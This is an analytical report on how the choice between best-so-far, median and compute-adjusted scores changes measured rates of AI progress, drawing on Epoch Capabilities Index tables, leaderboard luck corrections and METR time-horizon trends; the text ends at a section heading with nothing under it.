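# How the choice between frontier and typical results changes measured rates of AI progress

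## Three ways to measure the speed of progress

The speed of AI progress is the rate at which the measured abilities of AI models rise over time. Researchers usually estimate it from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as exam questions or software bugs, that many models attempt and are scored on. They plot the scores against the models' release dates and fit a line, whose slope is an estimate of the speed. The slope depends a good deal on which models they include and what they hold constant.

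Analysts commonly track the best score so far, the score of a typical new model, or the score achievable with a fixed amount of computing power. All three measures are defensible and can be calculated from the same data. The choice matters a lot for forecasting dangerous capabilities, because one model may be able to do something harmful well before most models can.

A small invented dataset shows how much the three measures can differ. Suppose developers release five models in one year and ten in the next, and all fifteen take the same test, which has no maximum score. Suppose also that using ten times as much training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model) raises the score by 8 points when nothing else about the training changes.

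| | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 88, 95, 100, 105, 112 | 86, 92, 96, 99, 102, 106, 109, 112, 116, 123 | |
| Best score so far | 112 | 123 | +11 |
| Median score of the year's releases | 100 | 104 | +4 |
| Training compute of the best model | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | ×10 |
| Best model's score, adjusted to 10²⁴ FLOP | 112 | 115 | +3 |

So progress ran at 11 points a year, or 4, or 3.

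### The frontier envelope

Write sᵢ for the score of model i and tᵢ for its release date. The frontier envelope is the best result achieved by each date:

M(t) = max { sᵢ : tᵢ ≤ t }

This line never falls. It rises only when a record-setting model is released, meaning one that scores higher than every earlier model in the dataset.

M(t) is a staircase, so its speed can be measured in more than one way. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepares its data in four ways: record-setting models only; the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; the best score on each day, carried forward flat until the next record; and the same daily series with straight lines between records. The last version is included because the flat staircase can rise when releases become more frequent, even if progress does not speed up. Imagine laboratories that improve by a steady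 10 points a year. If they release once a year, the flat staircase sits on average 5 points below their true level. If they release every month, it sits less than half a point below. Switching from yearly to monthly releases therefore lifts the staircase by more than 4 points, although the laboratories are improving no faster. Epoch AI's main conclusions held in all four versions.

The envelope is the right measure of what the best available model can do. If a single model that can break into well-defended networks is enough to cause the harm, the median model doesn't affect when the harm becomes possible. The envelope misleads forecasters who treat it as a measure of access. In the invented data, only one of the ten models released in year two reached 123, and M(t) doesn't measure how many people can use that model or what it costs to run.

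### The median release

For the typical model, take all releases in a window of length w, say a year, and find the middle one:

m(t) = median { sᵢ : t − w < tᵢ ≤ t }

The median is the score to expect from a new model picked at random. Unlike the highest score to date, it can fall. It describes models rather than users, who mostly use a few popular products, so it is only a proxy even for questions about access.

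Its main weakness is the composition effect, a change in an average caused by a change in which models are counted. For example, Epoch AI's data list twelve models from September 2024 with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale that fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Six of the twelve are different sizes of one Alibaba coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder, with scores from 87 to 119. The median is 122.4 with these six included and 131.5 without them. Alibaba's decision to publish the model in six sizes therefore lowered the month's typical result by about 9 points, but it did not affect the month's record, 136.6 for OpenAI's o1-mini.

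The median would also jump if developers stopped publishing small models, even though no model had improved. A forecaster who relies on the median needs to know whether the mix of releases stayed roughly the same over the period, which it rarely does. Developers also often make models small on purpose, so that they can run on a phone or a laptop, and a low median may therefore reflect what developers were aiming for more than what they were able to build.

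### The compute-adjusted rate

Better scores partly come from bigger training runs. To remove that part, split each score in two:

score = k · log(compute) + b(t)

Here k is the number of points that each tenfold increase in compute adds, and b is everything else, mainly better algorithms and data. The growth of b over time is the compute-adjusted rate. In the invented data, k is 8 and the new record-setting model used ten times the compute of the old one, so 8 of the 11 points gained came from compute and b rose by 3. Solving the same equation for compute at a fixed score gives the catch-up rate, which is how fast the compute needed to match an already achieved score falls.

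Finding k is the hard part with real models, because compute and algorithms improved together and a simple regression struggles to separate their effects. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) looked for models that differ in size but share a training recipe. They first placed 179 models on one capability scale, using scores from 38 benchmarks. They then estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, as the slope of capability against the logarithm of compute within each family. Using k, they computed b for every model with known compute and measured how fast b rose among models at the frontier.

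The frontier envelope in their data rose 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. For the same models on the same scale, the gain at fixed training compute was about 0.3 units a year, a little more than half the frontier rate.

The smaller number is much less certain. It ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 depending on which LLaMA family is used to obtain k, and at 0.5 most of the gap to the frontier rate disappears. As a check, Ho and colleagues also compared models directly, without the formula, by grouping those whose training compute was within a factor of √2 of a chosen level. Nineteen such groups gave rates from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median near 0.4. They also point out that such comparisons can be very misleading over short gaps. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training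 compute. Annualised, that fivefold saving becomes 5¹², an improvement of about 244 million times a year.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) made a similar adjustment for the cost of running a model on a benchmark, rather than the cost of training it. They fitted a time trend to scores, then fitted it again with the logarithm of the running cost as a second variable. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, holding cost fixed cut the trend by about half. On a competition mathematics test and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software-repair tasks, the trend fell much less, possibly because developers had made gains there through reinforcement learning, which does not directly make a model more expensive to run. The share of progress that came from higher spending therefore depends on the benchmark, and no standard correction applies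 to all of them.

A compute-adjusted rate is useful for forecasting what a group with a fixed budget will be able to do next year. It underestimates what the richest laboratory will do, because that laboratory's budget grows. Extrapolating the past frontier rate overestimates progress if compute growth slows.

### Why the best and the typical move at different speeds

In the invented data, the record gained almost three times as much as the median. Part of that difference comes from the arithmetic of maxima and is unrelated to AI.

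Treat the year's scores as n independent draws from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best of them is below some value v only if every one of them is, so the chance that the maximum is at most v equals the chance for a single draw, raised to the power n. The average value of the maximum then takes a simple form:

expected best = μ + σ · e(n)

The factor e(n) depends only on the pool size, the number of models or attempts from which the best is picked. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general integral, which for the largest draw becomes e(n) = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx, where φ is the density of the standard bell curve and Φ its cumulative probability. It has no convenient closed form, so people look it up. These values come from the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*:

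| Pool size n | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 | 2.51 | 2.75 |

Going from 10 models to 100 raises the expected best result by 0.97 standard deviations, so the frontier advances even though the mean is unchanged and no model has improved. The returns diminish quickly because each further step requires multiplying the number of models. Even with ten billion models, the expected best result is only about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean.

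A machine-learning team that tries many settings for a model and reports the best result is also reporting a maximum, so which of two methods looks better can depend on the number of tries. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) trained two kinds of text classifier, a logistic regression and a neural network, with 50 random settings each, and computed the expected best result for every number of tries. The logistic regression did better with fewer than 10 tries, and the neural network did better with more. The neural network's results varied more from one setting to the next, and because σ multiplies e(n), extra tries helped it more.

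The formula also splits the growth of a record into three parts:

change in expected best = (μ₂ − μ₁) + e(n₁) · (σ₂ − σ₁) + σ₂ · [e(n₂) − e(n₁)]

The record can rise because the centre rises, the spread widens, or the pool grows. Suppose the invented year-one scores come from a population with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and the year-two scores from one with mean 104 and standard deviation 12. The higher centre adds 4 points, the wider spread adds 1.16 × 2, or 2.3, and the larger pool adds 12 × (1.54 − 1.16), or about 4.5. The total is 10.8, close to the 11 points by which the record actually rose. This split is not unique, because changing the pool before the spread would shift a little between the last two parts. If developers had released 100 models in year two instead of 10, the expected record would have been 134 and the median still 104.

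This splits the same 11 points differently from the split that attributed 8 to compute and 3 to everything else, and the two overlap. If one laboratory trains with ten times the previous year's compute and the rest do not, the spread widens, and that change would count as spread in one split and as compute in the other.

For the purpose of spotting danger, the growth that comes from a larger pool of models is real, because the best of 100 models has its capabilities however many of the others fail. But a forecaster cannot assume that this growth will continue, since each further standard deviation requires multiplying the pool by a larger factor than the last. Starting from 100 models, gaining one more standard deviation would take a pool roughly 25 times as large.

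### Where the simple model fails

Real releases are not independent draws. Models from one family share data and training methods, and many small models learn from the outputs of larger ones, so a hundred releases may amount to far fewer separate attempts. The leading laboratories also aim for the record, with budgets that nobody else has. In the Epoch AI data, 23 models set a record among either reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem at length before answering) or non-reasoning models between March 2023 and June 2026. All 23 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, although dozens of other developers appear in the same table. Ninety extra models from small companies would have barely changed that frontier. The relevant sample size is the number of serious attempts at the record, many of which are training runs and prompts that a laboratory tried but never published.

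The simple model also shows that pool growth does not fully explain progress at the frontier. If models were draws from a population that never changed, the n-th model would set a record with probability 1/n, whatever the shape of the distribution, and a little over 200 models would produce about six records. The ECI data contain 18 from GPT-4 onwards, so the population did get better, at least at the top.

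Slow improvement in typical results does not prove that progress is slow. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among models that no earlier model beat on both price and score. Across all models, the decline was smaller by almost a factor of two. They attribute the difference to the many developers who optimise for speed or for abilities that the benchmark does not cover.

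Some analysts track a high quantile, a level that only a small share of results exceed, because a single outlier moves it less than it moves the maximum.

### Lucky winners

Actual benchmark scores, unlike the exact ones assumed so far, are partly luck, because a benchmark is a limited sample of tasks that may happen to suit a particular model. Good and bad luck cancel on average for a model chosen in advance, but choosing a model because it came first favors models that had good luck, so the winning score is too high on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

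Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of the effect on public leaderboards. They drew a random subset of a benchmark's tasks, with repeats allowed, ranked all the models again on that subset, and compared the new winner's score there with its score on the full set. They then averaged the excess over thousands of such draws and scaled it down to match the full number of tasks, to estimate how much luck adds to the top score. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 entries, the two tied leaders scored 79.2%, of which about 0.9 points was luck. That is slightly more than the median rise in the benchmark's top score in 2025, which was 0.8 points. Seven of that year's 13 rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

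Across 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 points on a test with 988 tasks to 3.86 points on one with 50. The effect of luck shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many. To test their correction, Xu and colleagues picked a winner on one half of each benchmark and scored it again on the other half. The first score was off by 2.38 points on average, and the correction reduced this to 0.73. The correction accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks. A record could be inflated further if test answers leaked into the training data or developers published only their good runs.

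If every record includes the same 0.9 points of luck, the luck doesn't affect the measured rate of progress, because it cancels when one record is subtracted from the next. But if the number of close competitors grows, or the field moves to a benchmark with fewer tasks, the luck increases and some of the measured progress is noise. A single new record by a small margin is therefore weak evidence of progress. The best of 100 models does have a real advantage in ability, but the part of its lead that comes from luck disappears on the next test.

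### Percentages and doubling times

Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks solved, which cannot exceed 100. Near that limit, even large improvements raise the score only slightly. For example, a model that goes from 98% to 99% gains one point by halving its errors.

The usual remedy is to stretch the scale at both ends. Gundlach and colleagues use the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of tasks solved. On that scale, the step from 98% to 99% is 0.70, while the step from 50% to 60% is only 0.41. Ho and colleagues model the score as σ(α(C − D)), where σ is now the logistic function (the S-shaped inverse of the logit), C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability.

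Raw percentages can reverse the comparison between the best and typical models. If a leading model at 90% and a typical one at 30% both improve by one logit unit, the leader rises to 96% and the typical model to 54%. In percentage points, the typical model improved four times as fast and the gap narrowed, even though both improved equally on the logit scale. The logit scale also relies on assumptions. Its S-curve is a convention that fits the data reasonably well, but other curves fit too. It also treats 0% and 100% as the limits, but guessing among four options earns 25% on a multiple-choice test, and faulty questions put the real ceiling of some benchmarks below 100%.

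Many forecasts express speed as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double when it grows at a constant percentage rate. If the quantity grows g-fold in a year, its doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln g. Doubling times make sense only for quantities with a true zero, such as compute, money or hours, and not for a capability index, whose zero is set by convention. For example, GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the scale of Ho and colleagues and 150 on the ECI, which uses the same method with different anchors, so "twice GPT-5" would mean a different level of capability on each.

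To get a doubling time anyway, they converted capability into a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. In their fit, each unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by e^3.69, or about 40. The frontier rate of 0.55 units a year therefore multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 each year, a doubling time of about four months (their main text rounds it to five). The fixed-compute rate of 0.3 gives a doubling time of about seven and a half months. A tenfold increase in the time horizon would take 14 months at the frontier rate, and 25 months if training compute stopped growing.

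## The Epoch Capabilities Index: the best release against the median release

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers weak models as well as strong ones, so we can compare the best release directly with the typical one. Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026 gives scores for 230 models released between February 2023 and August 2026. From the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2026, the median release gained about 17 points a year and the best release about 12. In the last of those three years, the best release gained more than the median, about 15 points compared with 10. Much of the difference in both periods comes from changes in which models the table includes.

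### How the index joins many benchmarks

No single benchmark can track progress for that long. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was a much better model. Similarly, o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

The index uses their solution, which is to link easy and hard tests through models that took more than one of them. The formula given earlier, σ(α(C − D)), lets each score be converted into the distance between a model's capability and a test's difficulty. In an invented example, three tests all have slope α = 1. Model X scores 90% on the easy test and 30% on the medium one. X's capability is therefore 2.20 units above the easy test's difficulty and 0.85 below the medium test's, so the medium test is 3.04 units harder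 than the easy one. Model Y scores 70% on the medium test and 20% on the hard one, so Y is 0.85 above the medium test and 1.39 below the hard one. Y is therefore 1.69 units more capable than X, and the hard test is 5.28 units harder than the easy one, although neither model took both. Y should also score about 98% on the easy test.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings of their models and benchmarks. No set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes fits real scores exactly, so their program searches for the set that minimizes the squared error between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme parameter values.

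The scores alone cannot determine the zero point or the size of a unit. For example, adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set both using WinoGrande, whereas the index uses two anchor models. One of their units equals about 24 ECI points, so their frontier rate of 0.55 units a year is about 13 ECI points a year, close to what Epoch AI found later.

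Because the fit covers all the data at once, new results can change old scores. In Epoch AI's table from earlier in the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released seven weeks before it, scored 161.3. In the September table, Fable 5 scored 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7. The recalculation made Fable 5 a record-setting model some time after its release.

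A single number also hides differences between skills. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place on the index with 166 points, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives separate scores by subject. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may get a low overall score despite being very capable in its own field. That matters for dangerous capabilities, because a model built only for breaking into computers might never appear on the general frontier.

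A high score doesn't guarantee useful work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### The speed of the frontier

Epoch AI fits one straight line to the record-setting reasoning models and another to the record-setting non-reasoning models. The reasoning line rises 14 points a year and is fitted to 13 models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The non-reasoning line rises 6 points a year and is fitted to 10 models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The reasoning line starts at 137.3 in mid-September 2024, almost 5 points above the non-reasoning line at that time.

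Epoch AI draws a 90% prediction interval around each line. The next record-setting model should fall within this range nine times out of ten. To build the interval, Epoch AI recalculated the index on 500 resampled versions of the data, fitted a new line each time, and added the usual scatter of models around the line.

| Line and date | Trend | 90% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 27 February 2025 (last model) | 135.6 | 130.3 to 140.4 |
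| Reasoning, 12 September 2024 (first model) | 137.3 | 133.3 to 140.6 |
| Reasoning, 9 June 2026 (last model) | 162.0 | 158.9 to 166.9 |
| Reasoning, extended to 1 January 2027 | 170.0 | 166.2 to 176.4 |

The interval for January 2027 is about 10 points wide, which is nearly nine months of progress at the trend rate. It also assumes that the trend continues without another break like the one in 2024.

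Thirteen models is a small sample, and some barely count as separate evidence. OpenAI's o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro each beat the previous record by less than half a point, well within the error of a single score. Five of the 13 are OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which use more computing power on each answer. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3 points more than the ordinary GPT-5.5 released on the same day, a gain that takes about 11 weeks at the trend rate. The frontier line therefore describes what users can get if they pay for the most expensive option.

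An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, estimated progress at 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 afterwards. It used 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 had set records. It fitted two line segments joined at a breakpoint, testing 5,000 possible dates and choosing the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. Resampling the data gave 90% intervals of 6 to 11 points a year for the first slope and 13 to 18 for the second. The speed-up could have been anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and its date anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024.

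The two analyses give fairly similar rates for recent progress, 14 and 15.5 points a year. Part of the gap is probably because the earlier analysis requires its segments to meet, so any jump makes the slope steeper. The later analysis has no such requirement, so it can fit the arrival of reasoning models as a jump of almost 5 points followed by a steady rise.

The older rates, 6 and 8.3, differ mainly because the lines start at different points. The earlier data include GPT-3.5, at 118.6 in March 2022, and so include the 7-point rise to GPT-4 a year later. The non-reasoning line starts with GPT-4, just after that rise and just before a long pause. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for about a year and that no model since has led for much more than three months. The frontier's measured rate of progress from GPT-4's release to the following February would therefore be zero.

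### Whether the speed-up is real

A change in slope can arise by chance, especially when the analyst also chooses the date of the change. To test how often this happens, Ho and colleagues simulated data in which progress never accelerated, then applied their own detection method, which fits two segments and flags a large enough increase in slope. The method falsely detected a speed-up 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. In the real data, they found a 1.95-fold speed-up in April 2024, just short of the 2-fold threshold they had set.

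More frequent releases cannot explain why the slope more than doubled. They could create a false speed-up by reducing the lag of the flat staircase, but the lag hardly changed. Non-reasoning records came about every 80 days, which at 6 points a year puts the flat line 0.7 points too low on average. Reasoning records came about every 53 days, which at 14 points a year puts it 1.0 points too low.

Release frequency can also affect a fitted line because a regression on record-setting models gives each release the same weight, so a quarter with many releases counts for more than a quarter with few. This is one reason Epoch AI's April 2026 report repeated its tests on the four versions of the data described earlier. The version limited to main named releases also shows whether the result depends on minor variants.

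The report compared eight curves on each version, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a finite date. More flexible curves nearly always fit past data better, so the analysts judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. For the ECI, they fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024, predicted everything later, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Their main measure was the average error over the next six months. They also checked whether leaving out single observations, or blocks of them for the daily data, would change which curve performed best.

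They ran this test on four measures of capability:

- the ECI;
- the time horizons published by the evaluation group METR, on a logarithmic scale;
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

Progress had accelerated on the first three measures. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best across them, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast after an initial jump. Those conclusions held for all four versions of the data. The shape of the growth remained unclear, because several accelerating curves predicted almost equally well on any one measure. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that the frontier sped up in 2024, but much less confident that it is still speeding up. The three results also aren't fully independent, because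 they cover many of the same models and some of the same mathematics problems.

WeirdML V2 was the exception. A single straight line fitted its scores best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI had adjusted the scores for guessing and for tasks on which nobody can reach 100%, so neither is likely to explain the result. The test's format may be the reason. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year of models released before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a break in the trend.

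The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train models on millions of problems. The 14-point rate may be too fast for dangerous skills that lack such a check, such as manipulating people over several months. Hacking does have one, because a computer can test whether an exploit works.

The evidence for a further speed-up in 2026 is weaker. Anthropic calculated its own version of the index for its system card on Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced that year. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes on that document, the slope rose 1.86-fold if the break is placed at Claude Opus 4.5, 2-fold at Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 4.28-fold at Claude Opus 4.6. The last choice implies a rate of 67 points a year, but it leaves the fewest models after the break. Mythos Preview's score was also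 very uncertain, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure it.

### The median release

Epoch AI publishes no trend for typical models, so the medians below are this report's own calculations from Epoch's table. Each median covers all the scored models released in a half-year, and the last column gives the best score reached by the end of that half-year.

| Half-year | Models | Median | Median without models labelled 13 billion parameters or smaller | Best so far |
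|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | 23 | 98.2 | 108.8 | 126.2 |
| 2023, second | 27 | 107.4 | 115.2 | 126.2 |
| 2024, first | 31 | 119.8 | 122.5 | 130.0 |
| 2024, second | 31 | 127.5 | 129.0 | 142.7 |
| 2025, first | 33 | 139.6 | 139.6 | 147.5 |
| 2025, second | 27 | 145.0 | 145.0 | 155.1 |
| 2026, first | 41 | 149.4 | 149.4 | 162.5 |

Over the three years, the median release gained 51 points, or about 17 a year, and the best release gained 36, or about 12 a year. The gap between them shrank from 28 points to 8 by the first half of 2025, then grew to 13. A forecaster using these numbers in mid-2025 would have thought that typical models were about to catch up with the best one, and a year later that they were falling behind.

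The median shows changes that the frontier envelope misses. GPT-4's lead kept the frontier flat in 2023, but the median rose by 9 points between the first and second halves of the year as other developers learned to train better models. The median also shows roughly how long exceptional performance takes to become typical. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and the median release passed its score about a year and a half later, in the second half of 2024. o3-pro came out in June 2025, and the median passed its score less than a year later, in the first half of 2026.

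### How much of the median's rise is a composition effect

Thirteen of the 23 models from the first half of 2023 have 13 billion parameters or fewer, according to their names. Many were early open-weight models such as Databricks' Dolly and Stability AI's StableLM. There are 11 models this small in each of the next two half-years, 5 in the second half of 2024, and none from 2025 onwards.

Leaving out models whose names indicate a small size raises the first median from 98.2 to 108.8 and doesn't change the last. The median's gain falls from 17 to 13.5 points a year, which removes about 70% of its advantage over the frontier. The rule misses a few small models, such as Microsoft's Phi-2, whose names don't include a size. A stricter rule might reduce the gain further.

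Developers kept making small models in 2025. Google released Gemma 3 that March in sizes from 1 to 27 billion parameters, for example, but only the largest is in the table. Small models are missing because of what Epoch AI and others chose to test. Epoch AI tries to cover as many models as possible but prioritizes those that might be at the frontier, and it requires results on at least four benchmarks. Many of those results come from developers or independent leaderboards, so they also influence which models qualify. The "typical release" in the table is therefore typical only of the models that enough people thought worth testing, and that group has changed over time.

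The reversal in the last year has a similar cause. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the median rose by 9.7 points and the best by 15.0, which looks as if the leaders were pulling away from everyone else. Splitting the models by developer gives a different picture:

| Developer | Median, first half of 2025 | Median, first half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 141.5 (21 models) | 155.4 (18 models) | +13.9 |
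| All others | 136.2 (12 models) | 148.3 (23 models) | +12.1 |
| All models | 139.6 (33 models) | 149.4 (41 models) | +9.7 |

Typical models improved by 12 to 14 points both among the three leading developers and among the other developers, close to the 15 points gained by the best model. The combined median rose less because the three leading developers' share of scored models fell from 64% in the first period to 44% in the second. Epoch AI added many more models from Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and others, which moved the combined median towards this weaker group.

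So neither result is strong evidence that the best and the typical release improve at very different speeds. Without the small models, the gap between them was 17 points in the first half of 2023 and 13 in the first half of 2026. Between those periods it ranged from 7.5 to 14 points, with no clear trend.

### Errors at the bottom of the scale

The early medians are also less accurate than the later ones. Most benchmarks in the index are too difficult to show differences between weak models, so those models' scores depend on a few old tests. The 90% interval for StableLM's 7-billion-parameter model runs from 33 to 72 points, compared with 156 to 161 for GPT-5.5.

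Some of this error does not affect the median. StableLM could score anywhere from 33 to 72 and still be at the bottom of its half-year, so the median would stay the same. Errors near the middle matter more, and the median model of the first half of 2023, ChatGLM2-6B, has an interval from 78 to 106.

Recalculating the index also changes the early median. The table behind Epoch AI's earlier estimate, which ends in December 2025, includes only 14 models from the first half of 2023, with a median of 94.0. Nine months later, the table had 23 models from that half-year, several of the old scores had risen by 3 to 5 points, and the median was 98.2. The best score changed by only 0.4 points. Combining the older starting median with the newer final one would give a gain of 18.5 points a year.

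The 2026 median score may be slightly too high, because many of the models are open-weight and Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. If so, the gap between open-weight and closed models is also larger than Epoch AI's estimate, which averages about four months and 8 points since January 2026.

The main problem at the top of the scale is missing models. Claude Mythos Preview is not in the September table, and laboratories also have internal models that nobody outside can test. The published frontier is the best model for which Epoch AI has enough results, so it gives too late a date for a danger that could come from inside a laboratory.

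### What the difference does to a forecast

Suppose, for illustration, that some dangerous ability appears at an ECI of 170; no one has established such a threshold. Epoch AI's frontier line reaches 170 on about 1 January 2027. The typical new release would have the ability later, on a date that depends heavily on how fast the median rises from its level in the first half of 2026. At the three-year average of 17 points a year, the median reaches 170 in June 2027. At 13 points, roughly what each group of developers achieved, it does so in November 2027, and at the latest annual rate of 10 points, in May 2028.

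The frontier date is also uncertain, but it depends less on such choices. Using 15.5 points a year instead of 14 from June 2026 would make it less than a month earlier. A government that needs its defences ready before the first capable model exists should plan around the frontier date, and should assume the true date may be earlier because of the missing models. The median dates are only a rough guide to when blocking access to a few leading models would no longer help. If one capable open-weight model is enough to spread the ability, control could fail long before the median reaches 170.

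The comparison has quickly changed again since June 2026. The 17 models released from July to 13 August had a median of 155.2, almost 6 points above the median for the first half of the year, while the best score stayed at 162.5. This is a small sample, and three of the 17 are versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. GPT-6 Astra then raised the best score to 166, the level that the September trend line reaches in late September 2026. But the scale had shifted slightly by then, since the strongest version of GPT-5.6 had gone from 161 to 162, so Astra would probably score a little below 166 on the September scale.

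## METR's time horizons: a trend fitted to frontier models

A point on the ECI means little outside the index. METR instead measures capability in hours, and its chart of time horizons against release dates shows a roughly exponential rise. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the chart with helping to build support for slowing AI development. METR fits its trend line only to record-setting models, so the line estimates the speed of the frontier rather than of typical releases. Adding the models that just missed a record barely changes the slope. The choice of tasks and starting year affects it much more, and the tasks are now too easy for the strongest models.

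### From test results to a doubling time

METR has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest up to 30 hours. METR times skilled professionals on the tasks, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human times, so it uses an expert's estimate.

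An AI model then attempts each task, typically six to eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the task's length and σ is the logistic function. METR estimates h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a model with h = 2 hours and β = 0.6 has a 70% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 30% chance of completing an 8-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β), which is 12 minutes.

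For the second step, METR plots the logarithm of each record-setting model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line:

log₂ h = a + b · date

The doubling time is 1/b. If b is 0.0076 doublings a day, the horizon doubles about every 131 days.

The 2 hours in a 2-hour horizon is how long the task takes people, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This matters for misuse because an attacker can often try again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, ten attempts would almost guarantee success on any of these tasks. With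 GPT-5, ten attempts might still fail on up to a third of them.

### Doubling times by task set and starting year

METR's first estimate, from March 2025, was that the frontier horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026, METR replaced its original 170 tasks with the current set, Time Horizon 1.1, which has 31 tasks of 8 hours or longer instead of 14. It published new estimates for both sets:

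| Models included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days, using the old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 131 days multiplies the horizon by about 7 a year, compared with 3.4 for the original 207 days.

The 131-day estimate predates a correction on 3 March 2026, when METR removed a penalty term from its software that had made the fitted curves slightly too shallow. In a note by Alexander Barry on its modelling choices, METR (2026) reported that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older ones less. The effect on the trend is small. The horizon doubled six and a half times between GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes. Cutting Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by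 20% removes about a third of a doubling, which would lengthen the doubling time by roughly 5%, to about 137 days.

The new tasks made a bigger difference than that, even though METR tested mostly the same AI models. The measured horizons of two older models, both versions of GPT-4, fell by 35% and 57%, while those of the newer GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, so the trend line became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It had no rigid rule for selecting them, so another reasonable selection could have given a different rate of progress.

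The starting year matters even more. Counting only models since 2024 gives a doubling time of 89 days, or growth of about 17-fold a year. That fits the acceleration in the ECI that year, but the estimate uses few models, and METR gives no interval for it. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January update, put recent growth at about 10-fold a year and growth before 2024 at about 3-fold. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow so much faster than the rest.

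### What happens when weaker models join the line

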